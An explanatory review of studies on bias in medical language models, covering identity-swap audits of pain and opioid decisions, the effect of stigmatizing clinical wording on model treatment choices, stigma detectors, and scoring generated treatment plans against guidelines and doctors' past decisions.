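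Each case appeared with eight identities, combining four races and two sexes. One version stated the identity ("a 38-year-old Black woman") and another only hinted at it through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose whether to give an opioid or how strong a painkiller to use. A White man in the same case was the baseline for the other seven identities.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, 25 had p-values below 0.05, and a researcher who had run only a few of those 25 could have published one as a finding.

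Changing the patient's identity altered the answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did. The typical difference between the two rates was half a percentage point, and the largest was 4.2 points. Because a low rate of change can hide a real bias, Young and Matthews also compared the average answers for each group. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings had uncertainty ranges that lay entirely within a quarter of a point of zero.

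Their data also show how easily the effect of changing identity can be compared with the wrong floor. Many models accept a "seed", a number that determines the random choices, so two runs with the same seed tend to vary less. When Gemma 3, a later version of the model in Rickman's study, received the same prompt with two different seeds, its decision about strong opioids changed 17.9% of the time. Changing the stated identity while keeping the seed altered only 5.7% of decisions, which makes the model look very steady against that floor. The fair comparison is with runs where both the identity and the seed changed, which altered 19.3% of decisions, close to the 17.9% floor.

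Six differences, all favoring Black patients, remained statistically significant under a less strict correction applied separately to each model's results. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning turned on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Offering more opioids is not always better care, but the clinician's reference answer in all 50 cases was to offer an opioid.

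The evidence is less conclusive on opioids than on pain ratings. The first part of the audit had only six cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in strong-opioid recommendations. In the larger second part, the uncertainty ranges for the Q-Pain opioid decisions extended to about 16 points. The audit detected no difference, but a gap of 10 points, which would matter to patients, remains possible.

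The choice of model affected the answers much more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%, while the reference answer was always the low dose. A hospital could choose a model that passes every fairness test in this audit but still often recommends too high a dose.

The audit also covered only ratings and choices. Young and Matthews stored the one-sentence explanation included in each answer but did not analyze it, so they would not have detected a Gemma-style summary that plays down a woman's disability.

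### When the explanation changes but the answer doesn't

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined models' explanations as well as their answers. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, first without an added identity and then beginning with a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, compared each pair of explanations and flagged unsupported assumptions about the patient's group.

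The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%), while the judge flagged 3,128 explanations. If each comparison produced at most one flag, as the judge's yes-or-no format suggests, at least 2,031 flags came from pairs whose answer stayed the same, so an audit of answers alone would have missed them. The most common named category was an assumed link between a disease and a group, followed by assumptions about lifestyle.

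It is unclear how many of these flags represent real stereotypes. No clinician checked them, and 1,932 fell into a catch-all "other" category. Some prompts also made no sense, because the software put its phrase in front of whatever the question already said. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old White man and, in the same sentence, a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The model's answer changed, and the judge flagged the explanation as a stereotype about White men, but a more obvious reason for the change is that the prompt described two different people.

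The 20.3% figure has similar problems. The added phrase could change the patient's age as well as race and sex, and the researchers did not subtract a noise floor, although they had run each original question ten times. The rates of changed answers listed for the six models also average 36%, not 20.3%. The study gives a good reason to examine explanations separately, but its numbers don't reliably estimate how common bias is.

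### What the reviews count

Systematic reviews report much more evidence of bias than the pain audit does. Omar and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2018 and July 2024 and found 24 that met their criteria. They report that 22 of these (91.7%) found bias, including 15 of 16 studies on gender and 10 of 11 on race or ethnicity.

The review's own table doesn't support these totals. It lists three studies that found no bias or no significant bias, and a fourth that found "minimal bias", so either 20 or 21 of the 24 studies found bias, depending on how the fourth is counted. Two of the studies without a significant result were about race, so at most nine of the 11 studies on race can have found bias.

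The 91.7% is the share of studies that found any bias, however small, not the share of models that are biased or of cases in which a model treats patients unfairly. Several of the 24 studies examined recommendation letters, advice to students, legal text or pictures of surgeons rather than patient care. Seven of the 24 failed, or may have failed, to deal properly with other factors that could have explained their results.

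Omar and colleagues also warn that studies without a positive result are less likely to be published. Suppose 50 teams test models for bias and 22 find it. If all 22 publish but only two of the other 28 do, a reviewer will see 24 studies, 91.7% of which found bias, although only 44% of the teams did. Nobody knows how many unpublished results exist, so this example shows only how large the effect could be.

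One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned comparisons before collecting data. Young and Matthews, whose own audit was not preregistered, cite a preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. They also cite two larger reviews, of 38 and 92 studies, that describe bias as pervasive. These findings probably differ partly because of the models' age, since the same Q-Pain cases had revealed significant differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and partly because of stricter statistics.

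### Labels, names and real records

An explicit label such as "Patient: a 38-year-old Black woman" is an artificial cue. Developers train chat models to be careful about race, and the label may trigger that caution when a real record, with its scattered hints about race, would not. Young and Matthews therefore also tested names. They expected the models to give lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids to patients with Black and Hispanic names, but found no such pattern.

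The choice of names can also skew the comparison. Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but almost the whole difference came from one of the two White male names. The other patients' scores were on average 0.133 points higher than those for "Greg Baker" and 0.010 points higher than those for "Todd Walsh". An audit that used only Greg Baker could have reported a quirk of one name as a bias against White men.

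Other details about the patient can hide a bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, such as "9/10". Two of the four models repeated that number every time, so their ratings could not differ by race. Real notes often include such ratings, and a model's pain score may then not reflect how it would judge the patient's symptoms.

Swapping a few words in a full record, as Rickman did, is closer to actual use, but it also creates unusual patients, whose label doesn't match the rest of the record. The nursing notes that Adam and colleagues studied contained many indirect clues to race, which would remain if a Black patient's label were changed to "White". If the model relies on those clues more than the label, the test will underestimate the bias.

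### What the swap can't show about the cause

A counterfactual test can show that the patient's identity changed the output, but not where the model learned to respond that way. In Rickman's study, the two versions of each record gave the same facts in the same words, so Gemma introduced the difference itself. It may have learned to do so from its training data, such as web pages, medical articles or the example answers used for fine-tuning. The care records alone can't explain the difference, because Llama 3 was given the same records and its output showed none.

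The direction of a bias is only weak evidence of its source. Yang and colleagues found patterns that resemble real disparities, which a model could learn from medical records or from articles about those disparities. The few differences in the pain audit that favored Black patients were the opposite of the historical pattern in pain treatment. They might come from later training meant to prevent discrimination, but the audit didn't test this.

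Tracing a bias to clinical notes requires changing the model's training as well as the patient's identity. A developer could run the same swapped records through a model before and after training it on a hospital's notes. If the gap between men and women appeared only afterwards, that training would be the likely cause. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Hurtful Words* for models predicting hidden words, but none of the studies of generated text described here did so.

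The swap also cannot detect bias that is already in the records. Suppose social workers describe women's needs more vaguely than men's. A counterfactual test turns a vague record about a woman into an equally vague one about a man. A model that summarizes both faithfully will pass, but women will still get vaguer summaries when the council uses it on the original records. Detecting this requires an independent assessment of each patient's needs to compare with the original record.

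## Stigmatizing language passing from the record into generated text

To test whether a record's tone affects treatment decisions, researchers keep the patient and the clinical facts the same and change how the note describes the patient. Swapping the patient's identity doesn't test this because it leaves the tone unchanged. If the treatment decision changes when the description does, the wording is the likely cause. Researchers tried this method on doctors several years before they tried it on language models.

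### Trainee doctors and two versions of one note

In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues randomly gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) reprints some of the wording that differed. In the neutral note, the man "is in obvious distress" and typically needs opioids for his pain crises. In the other, he "appears to be in distress" and is "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently".

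The trainees rated their attitude to the patient on a scale from 7 to 35. The residents also chose his pain treatment, which the researchers scored from 2 to 7 for intensity. In the corrected results, published in *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019), the average attitude score was 20.3 after the stigmatizing note and 25.1 after the neutral one. The treatment scores were 4.7 and 5.3, a slightly smaller gap than in the original publication.

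Trainees who recognized the language as stigmatizing still tended to treat the pain less aggressively, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine.

The study used one invented patient and trainees from one academic center, and only 54% of those invited took part. The notes differed in content as well as tone. Only the stigmatizing version mentions that the man's girlfriend asks for a bus token, which hints at poverty.

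### Nine models and four patients

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment on nine language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinicians wrote a neutral note for each of four invented patients: one with sickle cell disease, one with obesity and knee pain, one with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and one with fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm). Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2018 study, and the sickle cell note reuses much of that study's text.

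The researchers then replaced up to 21 phrases in each note with stigmatizing ones. Seven expressed doubt about the patient, seven blamed him and seven maligned his character. Vital signs and test results stayed the same. In the knee examination, for example, "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" became "poor effort with range of motion testing".

Each note had 15 versions: one neutral version, nine with 1, 4 or 7 phrases of a single type, and five with 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 phrases of mixed types. Varying the patient's name, age, sex and race (or sexual orientation, in the sickle cell case) gave 128 variants of each version. This produced 1,920 queries per model and condition, or 69,120 treatment decisions in all.

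Each model had to choose one of four options, presented in shuffled order. The least intensive option scored 0, the two intermediate ones 50 and the most intensive 100:

| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity and knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
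| Cirrhosis and swollen legs | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to drain fluid, or refer for transplant evaluation | Both |
| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also prescribe pregabalin, or complete forms for changes at work | Both |

All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing phrase produced a statistically significant change, and treatment scores kept falling as the number of phrases rose. Phrases expressing doubt lowered the scores most, followed by those that blamed or maligned the patient. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed most and GLM-5 least, and some models barely changed their decisions for some conditions.

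Fibromyalgia showed the largest effect and sickle cell disease the smallest. Huang and colleagues suggest that doubt matters more when there are no objective findings to counter it. The sickle cell effect may also be small because the 2018 note is well known, and a model that had learned about the experiment in training might have handled that case more carefully.

Stigmatizing language affected decisions far more than the patient's name, age, sex, race or sexual orientation did. This is consistent with the November pain audit, in which changing a patient's identity made little difference. But the comparison between language and identity is uneven, because ten of the 14 stigmatizing versions contained four or more phrases, while the identity changes were only a few words. Comparing a single phrase with a single identity label would be fairer.

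The experiment's 69,120 decisions also concern only four patients, since all 128 variants of each note describe the same patient. The statistical tests therefore show that the effect is consistent for these four patients, not that it applies to most patients. The researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off, or set it to the minimum in models that didn't allow this. Newer models, or the same models with more reasoning, may respond differently.

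### When the wording changes the facts

Some of the substitutions changed the meaning as well as the tone. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while in the stigmatizing version he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". "Sometimes" and "frequently" describe different rates of extra opioid use, and a careful doctor might respond differently to them.

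A stigmatizing note can also omit the reasons for a patient's behavior. In the neutral note, the same man had trouble getting to an appointment and couldn't refill his hydroxyurea, a drug that prevents crises, because he has moved and must wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatizing version also mentions the three blocks, but not as the reason he "no-showed" and was "poorly compliant".

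Part of the measured effect could therefore come from differences in information rather than tone. The knee examination is a cleaner test of tone, though "poor effort" also blames the patient for a limitation that is put down to pain in the neutral note. Real notes mix judgment and fact in the same way, so the full experiment may be a realistic test of how a model responds to them, but it is a weaker test of tone alone.

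Huang and colleagues also gave the models a ten-item questionnaire, adapted from the scale in the 2018 study, about their attitude to the patient. Scores fell for every model and condition. One item is about how likely the patient is to "fail to comply with medical advice", which a model can answer from a note that calls him noncompliant. Others are about how much the model likes or respects the patient. The answers show how a model fills in a form after reading the note. They do not necessarily predict its treatment decisions, which were much less uniform.

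### Whether less intensive care is worse care

The treatment score is higher when a patient gets more treatment, whether or not the patient needs it. A knee patient scores 100 for getting both an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon, but some patients need neither. The sickle cell patient already takes a large daily dose of opioids, so he may need a strong dose now. But he is also sleepy and won't keep his oxygen mask on, which could be a reason for caution. A fall from 100 to 50 could therefore mean worse treatment or less overtreatment.

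One model in the November pain audit usually recommended too high an opioid dose. If a stigmatizing phrase led that model to recommend the low dose, its answer would improve, even though the phrase is not a valid reason to lower the dose.

If two notes contain the same facts, a patient's chance of getting a scan shouldn't depend on whether the doctor wrote "reports" or "claims", so the experiment can reveal a problem even without a known correct answer. To tell whether such a difference harms patients, researchers need an outside standard, such as the patients' later outcomes.

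*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used that standard. They used real emergency records from two US hospitals to match pairs of patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one in each pair later deteriorated. Several models had to choose which patient in each pair should get priority. Given neutral clinical information, the models did much better than chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

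The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary. The choice switched to the healthier patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons when they described the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department, and in up to 9.5% when they added a history of psychiatric emergencies. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

Another comparison used stigmatizing and neutral wordings of the same idea, such as describing a patient as a frequent visitor or as an established patient with several chronic conditions. The stigmatizing wording caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful switches than the neutral wording. This is better evidence about tone than the 9.4% figure, because random variation between runs should affect both versions about equally. The comparison also shows that lower priority can mean worse care, since these patients did get sicker.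 Still, choosing between two patients is simpler than managing a full waiting room, and the results varied widely by model.

### How often models write such terms themselves

The word "noncompliant" in a record can affect a model's decision, its generated text, or both, so measuring how often the word reappears is a separate task from measuring its effect on decisions.

The largest count comes from an August 2026 preprint by Yang, Gu and colleagues. According to Yesil Science's summary, *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), they tested 107 models on 35 tasks using real clinical data, for a total of 3,745 combinations of model and task. Software validated by a psychiatrist found judgmental or stereotyping terms in the models' reasoning in 84.06% of these combinations.

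The rates within each combination were much lower, ranging from 0% to 33.33%, with averages of 1.97% for open models and 1.60% for proprietary ones. If the rate is the share of answers containing a stigmatizing term, these averages are consistent with the higher figure, because a model that uses such a term in 2% of its answers has about an 87% chance of using one at least once in 100 answers.

Reasoning models had a higher average rate than other models (2.35% against 1.70%). They also generally write more text, so they have more chances to use a listed term. Models built for medicine did not do significantly better than general ones.

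The model's rate was higher than that of the source notes in 19.76% of the combinations, or about 740. In the other 80% or so, the models used these terms no more often than the clinicians had. Yesil Science concludes that AI "multiplies" human flaws, but some of the excess may be due to chance if the researchers counted any excess, however small. The figure also compares overall rates, so it can't show whether a model widened a difference between groups of patients.

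The preprint also reports a correlation of −0.304 between a model's stigma rate and its accuracy, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Yesil Science takes this to mean that biased language makes clinical reasoning worse, but weaker models might both make more mistakes and use more stigmatizing language.

Stigmatizing terms can also appear when the model has no patient notes to copy. Wang and colleagues (2025) at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, put 60 clinical questions to 14 models. More than 35% of the answers about alcohol and drug use contained stigmatizing language, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review by de Vries and Schaub (2026), reports that labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic" were especially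 common in this study when the question contained them.

So the input route and the training route probably both contribute, although the training text need not have been clinical notes.

This 35% isn't comparable to the roughly 2% in the August preprint. Questions about addiction tend to elicit words like "alcoholic", while many clinical tasks don't involve addiction. The two teams also defined stigmatizing language differently and used different methods to detect it.

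De Vries and Schaub describe experiments by Mittal and colleagues in which stigmatizing AI-generated text made readers more punitive toward people with opioid use disorder and less supportive of treatment. Text written to avoid stigma led to more compassionate responses.

### Word lists, classifiers and language models as detectors

All these rates depend on the detector. The simplest is a word list, which would flag "junky" as stigmatizing even when it describes a cough. A trained classifier, like the one Sun and colleagues built, takes context into account. A general language model can instead work from instructions. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* prompts a model to judge whether a particular word, such as "confrontational", is stigmatizing in its sentence.

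*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) compares the three approaches on language about addiction. It uses a small Llama model, either with guidelines in the prompt or fine-tuned on labeled MIMIC notes. The F1 scores below combine the share of notes of each kind that the detector finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

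| Test notes | Word list | Llama with guidelines | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.680 | 0.890 | 0.970 |
| MIMIC, only notes with a listed term | 0.340 | 0.690 | 0.896 |
| Wisconsin, half of them stigmatizing | 0.849 | not tested | 0.978 |
| Wisconsin, 0.72% of them stigmatizing | 0.699 | not tested | 0.759 |

The last two rows show the fine-tuned model at the same hospital system. Its score fell mainly because stigmatizing notes were rare. The measured rate depends on two kinds of error:

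measured rate = (share of stigmatizing texts caught × true rate) + (share of neutral texts wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a detector catches 98% of stigmatizing notes and wrongly flags 2% of neutral ones. If half the notes in a set are stigmatizing, 98% of its flags are correct. If the true rate is 0.72%, only about a quarter are correct, because in 10,000 notes it flags about 71 of the 72 stigmatizing notes and about 199 neutral ones. The measured rate is then 2.7%, nearly four times the true rate.

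The choice of settings can matter even more. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes without fine-tuning them. The larger model, with examples in its prompt, caught 94.1% of stigmatizing notes but cleared only 47.4% of neutral ones. The smaller model, without examples, caught 2% of stigmatizing notes and cleared 99.7% of neutral ones. If 10% of a hospital's notes were stigmatizing, the first would flag about 57% of all notes and the second about 0.5%.

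A detector that works well in one department may also fail in another. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector made by fine-tuning GatorTron on childbirth notes from a New York hospital. It scored 0.96 on similar notes but 44% lower on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, partly because the same word can be neutral in one specialty and judgmental in another. The detector also covered "privileging" language, which presents a patient favorably. A list of insults would miss a bias in which doctors praise one group more than another.

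The people who label the notes also make mistakes. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, an addiction specialist reviewed 186 supposed false positives from the model that had guidelines in its prompt. The original label was wrong in 22 of them.

Errors like these could change the August results considerably. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean answers, those false flags would account for about half of a 2% average rate. With 100 answers per combination, it would also flag at least one answer in 63% of combinations even if no answer were stigmatizing. The detector may also make different errors on hospital shorthand than on a model's tidy prose, which complicates comparisons between models and the source notes.

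Some of the words that detectors count as stigmatizing were once standard terminology. The most common phrases in the labeled MIMIC notes were "etoh abuse" (shorthand for alcohol abuse) and "alcohol abuse". Alcohol abuse was a formal psychiatric diagnosis in the United States until 2013, by which time all the MIMIC-III notes had been written. A model that repeats the phrase today may be reproducing outdated terminology or accurately copying the name of an old diagnosis.

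### Changing the words and changing the decision

Prompt instructions can remove many of these terms. In the August preprint, targeted prompts cut models' stigma rates by up to 91.91% without reducing performance, according to Yesil Science. A reduction that large would lower a 2% rate to about 0.16%.

Prompts also helped in the study by Wang and colleagues, though de Vries and Schaub describe the models' behavior as still inconsistent and sensitive to wording. Sethi and colleagues put the reduction at almost 30%. The starting rate was a little over 35%, so about 6% of answers would still contain stigmatizing language if the reduction is in percentage points, or about 25% if it is relative.

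Prompts can also make a model's language seem less stigmatizing than it is. If a developer tells a model to avoid the words on a guideline's list and then counts those words, the rate will fall even if the model finds other ways to blame the patient. For example, replacing "refused" with "was unwilling to engage with" avoids the listed word but is hardly kinder to the patient.

Huang and colleagues instead tried to change the decisions, testing two remedies on the model that had shown the most bias for each condition. The first, increasing the model's step-by-step reasoning, reduced the effect of stigmatizing language but didn't eliminate it. It helped least when the notes contained many stigmatizing phrases. With the cirrhosis note, Gemini's improvement almost disappeared at the highest phrase counts.

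The second remedy had the model rewrite the note in neutral language before making the decision. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and included instructions to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than extra reasoning, and neither substantially improved the attitude scores.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify stigmatizing language even though it influences them. Missing information could also explain the result. A careful rewrite of a note in which the sickle cell patient "no-showed" and was "poorly compliant" could say that he missed his appointment and didn't take his hydroxyurea regularly. It couldn't say that he was unable to get a refill, because the stigmatizing note omits that and the prompt forbids additions. The neutral rewrite would still contain less in his favor than the original neutral note.

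The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model doesn't recognize the stigmatizing language, a fine-tuned detector could mark the phrases. If the note no longer gives the reason for the missed dose, someone has to look for it in another note or ask the patient. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could have experts rewrite the stigmatizing notes under the same rule against additions. If the experts' versions restored the original decisions, the models' rewriting would be the problem.

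The success of prompts in August doesn't contradict the failure of rewriting in May, because the two remedies act at different points. An instruction about wording applies to what the model writes, but the stigmatizing note remains in its input and can still influence the decision. Suppose a model is given a note that a patient "claims" to have followed his exercises and "failed" to wear his knee brace. Without the instruction, it might write that he is noncompliant and should continue the current plan. The instruction might change "noncompliant" to "has found the brace difficult to use" but leave the plan the same. A detector would then record an improvement in the wording even though the patient still would not get a scan.

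*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) argues that multiple-choice tests miss stigmatizing language in the reasoning that leads to an answer. A model can choose the right treatment and still describe the patient in stigmatizing terms that affect the next doctor who reads the text.

The August results give a reason to doubt that the words caused the errors. If stigmatizing terms in the reasoning made models less accurate, removing most of them should have raised accuracy, but Yesil Science reports only that performance did not get worse. A direct test would give models both the neutral and the stigmatizing notes, with and without the instruction about wording, and record the terms they use and their treatment decisions in all four cases.

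## Generated treatment plans checked against guidelines and past decisions

A model's treatment plan can agree with what the patient's doctor did, with the guideline, with both or with neither. Papers often report agreement with the doctor as "accuracy", which is easy to mistake for agreement with the guideline. These invented cases show the four combinations:

| | Plan follows the guideline | Plan departs from the guideline |
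|---|---|---|
| **Plan matches the doctor's** | A woman has diseased arteries. Her doctor prescribed a statin, and the model proposes one. | A man has high uric acid but no symptoms. His doctor prescribed allopurinol, which the guideline does not support, and the model proposes it too. |
| **Plan differs from the doctor's** | A woman with heart failure went home on two of the four recommended groups of drugs. The model proposes all four. | A man has diseased arteries. His doctor prescribed a statin, and the model proposes only a change of diet. |

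A score based on the doctor's decisions would reward the model for the allopurinol and penalize it for the four heart failure drugs. A score based on the guideline would do the opposite, though the doctor may have had a good reason to leave some of those drugs out.

A model's score against guidelines and its score against doctors' past decisions are poor predictors of each other unless the model agrees with the doctors very often. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects patients' real outcomes, cites large studies from 2003 and 2012 in which about 55% to 60% of care followed guidelines. Suppose the figure is 57%. A model that copied every decision would follow the guideline 57% of the time. If it matched the doctors in 90% of cases, it would follow the guideline in 47% to 67% of cases. If it matched them in only 31%, it could follow the guideline always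 or never, provided that the guideline accepts more than one treatment for most patients.

### How word-overlap scores work

Developers often score a generated plan by counting the words it shares with the doctor's plan. The two standard measures are ROUGE and BLEU. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and its usual form is:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the doctor's text + words in the model's text)

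ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BLEU measures how much of the model's text also appears in the doctor's, and lowers the score if the model's text is shorter. BLEU-2 counts single words and pairs, while BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four words. A perfect score is 1 or 100, depending on the paper.

Suppose the doctor of the man with high uric acid wrote "Start allopurinol 100 mg daily and recheck uric acid in three months". Three possible model outputs would score as follows:

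| Model's plan | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start allopurinol 100 mg daily and recheck uric acid in six months | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Start allopurinol 1000 mg daily and recheck uric acid in three months | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| No allopurinol without symptoms; recheck uric acid in three months | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Measures that compare the wording of a generated plan with what a hospital's doctors wrote can give the lowest score to the only plan that follows the guideline. They can also score a tenfold overdose the same as a later follow-up appointment, because each changes one word. These measures can show that a model has learned to write like the hospital's doctors, but not that its plans are good.

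### Models trained on past plans

Several teams have trained models on hospital records and scored them mainly in this way. An early example is *CancerLLM*, by Li, Blaes and colleagues (2024). They further trained Mistral 7B, a small general model, on about 2.7 million clinical notes and 500,000 pathology reports from 31,465 cancer patients at the University of Minnesota. They then fine-tuned it on other notes to write the plan from everything up to the doctor's assessment.

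CancerLLM reproduced the doctor's plan word for word in 15.72% of the test notes. It scored 71.09 on BLEU-2 and 79.41 on ROUGE-L, out of 100. Li and colleagues do not report checking the generated plans against a cancer guideline.

Part of the score had little to do with treatment. One doctor's plan kept a patient off work until November, and the model lost points for suggesting stretches instead. Another plan included a visit on October 20, a date the model could not have predicted from medical knowledge. Training on millions of notes also made only a modest difference, with CancerLLM averaging 55.40 across the three measures, compared with 52.42 for Mistral 7B.

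Hsu, Dao and colleagues (2025) used clinical notes in *MEDPLAN* as both training data and input. They fine-tuned small medical models on notes written at a Taiwanese hospital in 2021. When the system writes a new plan, it also retrieves the patient's earlier notes and those of similar patients, including the treatment plans.

Much of the score came from earlier notes. With fine-tuning alone, one of the models had a BLEU score of 0.05 out of 1. Adding the patient's own earlier notes raised it to 0.29, and adding other patients' notes raised it to 0.31. Doctors often continue a previous plan, so repeating it is a good way to predict what they will write next, but it also carries outdated prescriptions forward.

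Two general OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, scored below 0.03 on the same test without fine-tuning, even though they were given the patient's history. This doesn't show that their plans were medically worse, because a general model writing in full sentences would share few words with a doctor's terse note, whatever treatment it recommended.

### When clinicians grade the plans

Grades from clinicians are better than word counts, but they can rest on the same assumption that the original doctor was right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Open-Source Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on cases from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona to write the radiation treatment for a given diagnosis. They selected 7,903 cases and set aside 403 for testing. Fine-tuning raised the ROUGE-1 score of one model, Llama 2, from 0.08 to 0.53.

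Two trainee radiation oncologists then graded the test plans from 1 (best) to 5 and found about 65% clinically acceptable. But the scale defined grade 2 as a "minor deviation from the physician's plan" and grade 3 as a more significant, potentially unsafe deviation. A plan could therefore get a worse grade for differing from the physician's even if a guideline supported it, and an outdated plan could get the best grade if the physician had chosen it.

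Wang and colleagues say that their hospital closely follows the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centers. If so, checking plans against the guidelines and against the hospital's past decisions would give similar results, but the study doesn't test this. The researchers removed patients whose records contained an alternative main plan, so that each diagnosis had one right answer. This makes training simpler, but it leaves out patients for whom the doctors saw more than one option.

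The most recent of these models generate treatment plans for diabetes. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models Fine-Tuned on Electronic Health Records*, He, Zhang and Li (2026) fine-tuned three small models on outpatient records from West China Hospital in Chengdu, almost all from January and February 2022. Fine-tuning raised the best model's BLEU-4 score from 50.84 to 67.93.

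Five endocrinologists also rated 300 recommendations. The best model's average score for appropriate treatment rose from 3.28 to 4.72 out of 5 after fine-tuning. The raters didn't know which model had written which plan, but they may have guessed, since the fine-tuned model wrote like a hospital order form and the original wrote a general essay on diabetes care. Thirty-two of the 300 recommendations (10.7%) struck at least one rater as potentially risky.

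In one example from the paper, the patient is a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high blood fats. The printed input gives none of his current drugs or doses, but the fine-tuned model wrote the same prescription as his doctor, for 11 units of insulin a day and 5 mg of a diabetes tablet. It could not have worked out the insulin dose from the information shown. 11 units may be common in the hospital's records, the training data may have included another of his visits, or the paper may print only part of the input.

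The model left out one of the drugs in the doctor's plan, the statin atorvastatin. This counts as only a few missing words in a word-overlap score, but for a man with diabetes and high blood fats it could be the most important error in the plan. The prototype can look up diabetes guidelines, but He and colleagues don't report how often its recommendations follow them.

### A doctor's habit in a model's letters

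Hou, Bert and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning a Local LLaMA-3 Large Language Model*, found an unusually clear case of a model learning a habit from records. They trained a small Llama model on 14,479 letters that a German university hospital sent between 2010 and 2023. The model writes the body of a letter from the date, the doctor's name, the patient's history and the treatment the doctor has planned or recommended.

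In letters generated for one senior physician, the patient's reported response depended on one word in the input. The model wrote that the patient had agreed to a "planned treatment", but always wrote that the patient needed time to think about a "recommended treatment". The effect was mostly specific to this doctor, so the model had probably learned it from the doctor's old letters.

This is harmless when the habit fits the facts. In another test case, the input said the hospital planned to evaluate whether the patient could have brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radiation source inside the body. The model wrote that she had agreed to the treatment and added appointments for it, but in the real letter she had turned it down. The word "planned" may have triggered the error, although Hou and colleagues don't test that explanation.

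Hou and colleagues warn that ROUGE has serious limits in medicine. They also had five physicians rate ten of the letters, which scored an average of 2.96 out of 4 for correctness and 3.44 for practical benefit. This model and CancerLLM date from 2024 and are small even for that year, so their error rates are weak evidence about newer systems.

### Surgery or a catheter valve

The most informative guideline checks on real patients used general models that had not been fine-tuned on the hospital's notes. These checks can show that a plan departs from the guideline, but not that the model learned the departure from those notes.

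*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 80 patients in Berlin with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Doctors can replace the valve in open surgery or insert a new one through a catheter. The 2021 European guideline generally favors surgery for patients under 75 at low surgical risk, and a catheter valve for older or higher-risk patients. In 2022 the hospital's heart team, a group of specialists who decide together, chose surgery for 24 patients and a catheter valve for 56.

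The researchers asked nine models to make this choice ten times for each patient. They compared the models' answers with the heart team's decisions, after checking that those decisions did not deviate substantially from the guideline. Agreement with the doctors was therefore also a reasonable measure of agreement with the guideline for these patients.

The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A model that recommended a catheter valve for every patient would agree with the heart team 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

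When the models read the original medical reports, kappa ranged from −0.47 to 0.22. All but one recommended catheter valves too often, up to about 1.5 times as often as the heart team did. Adding a summary of the guideline to the prompt made little difference for most models. Replacing the reports with short case summaries written by physicians helped much more, and with both changes the best model reached a kappa of 0.63. A simple flowchart based on the guideline did about as well.

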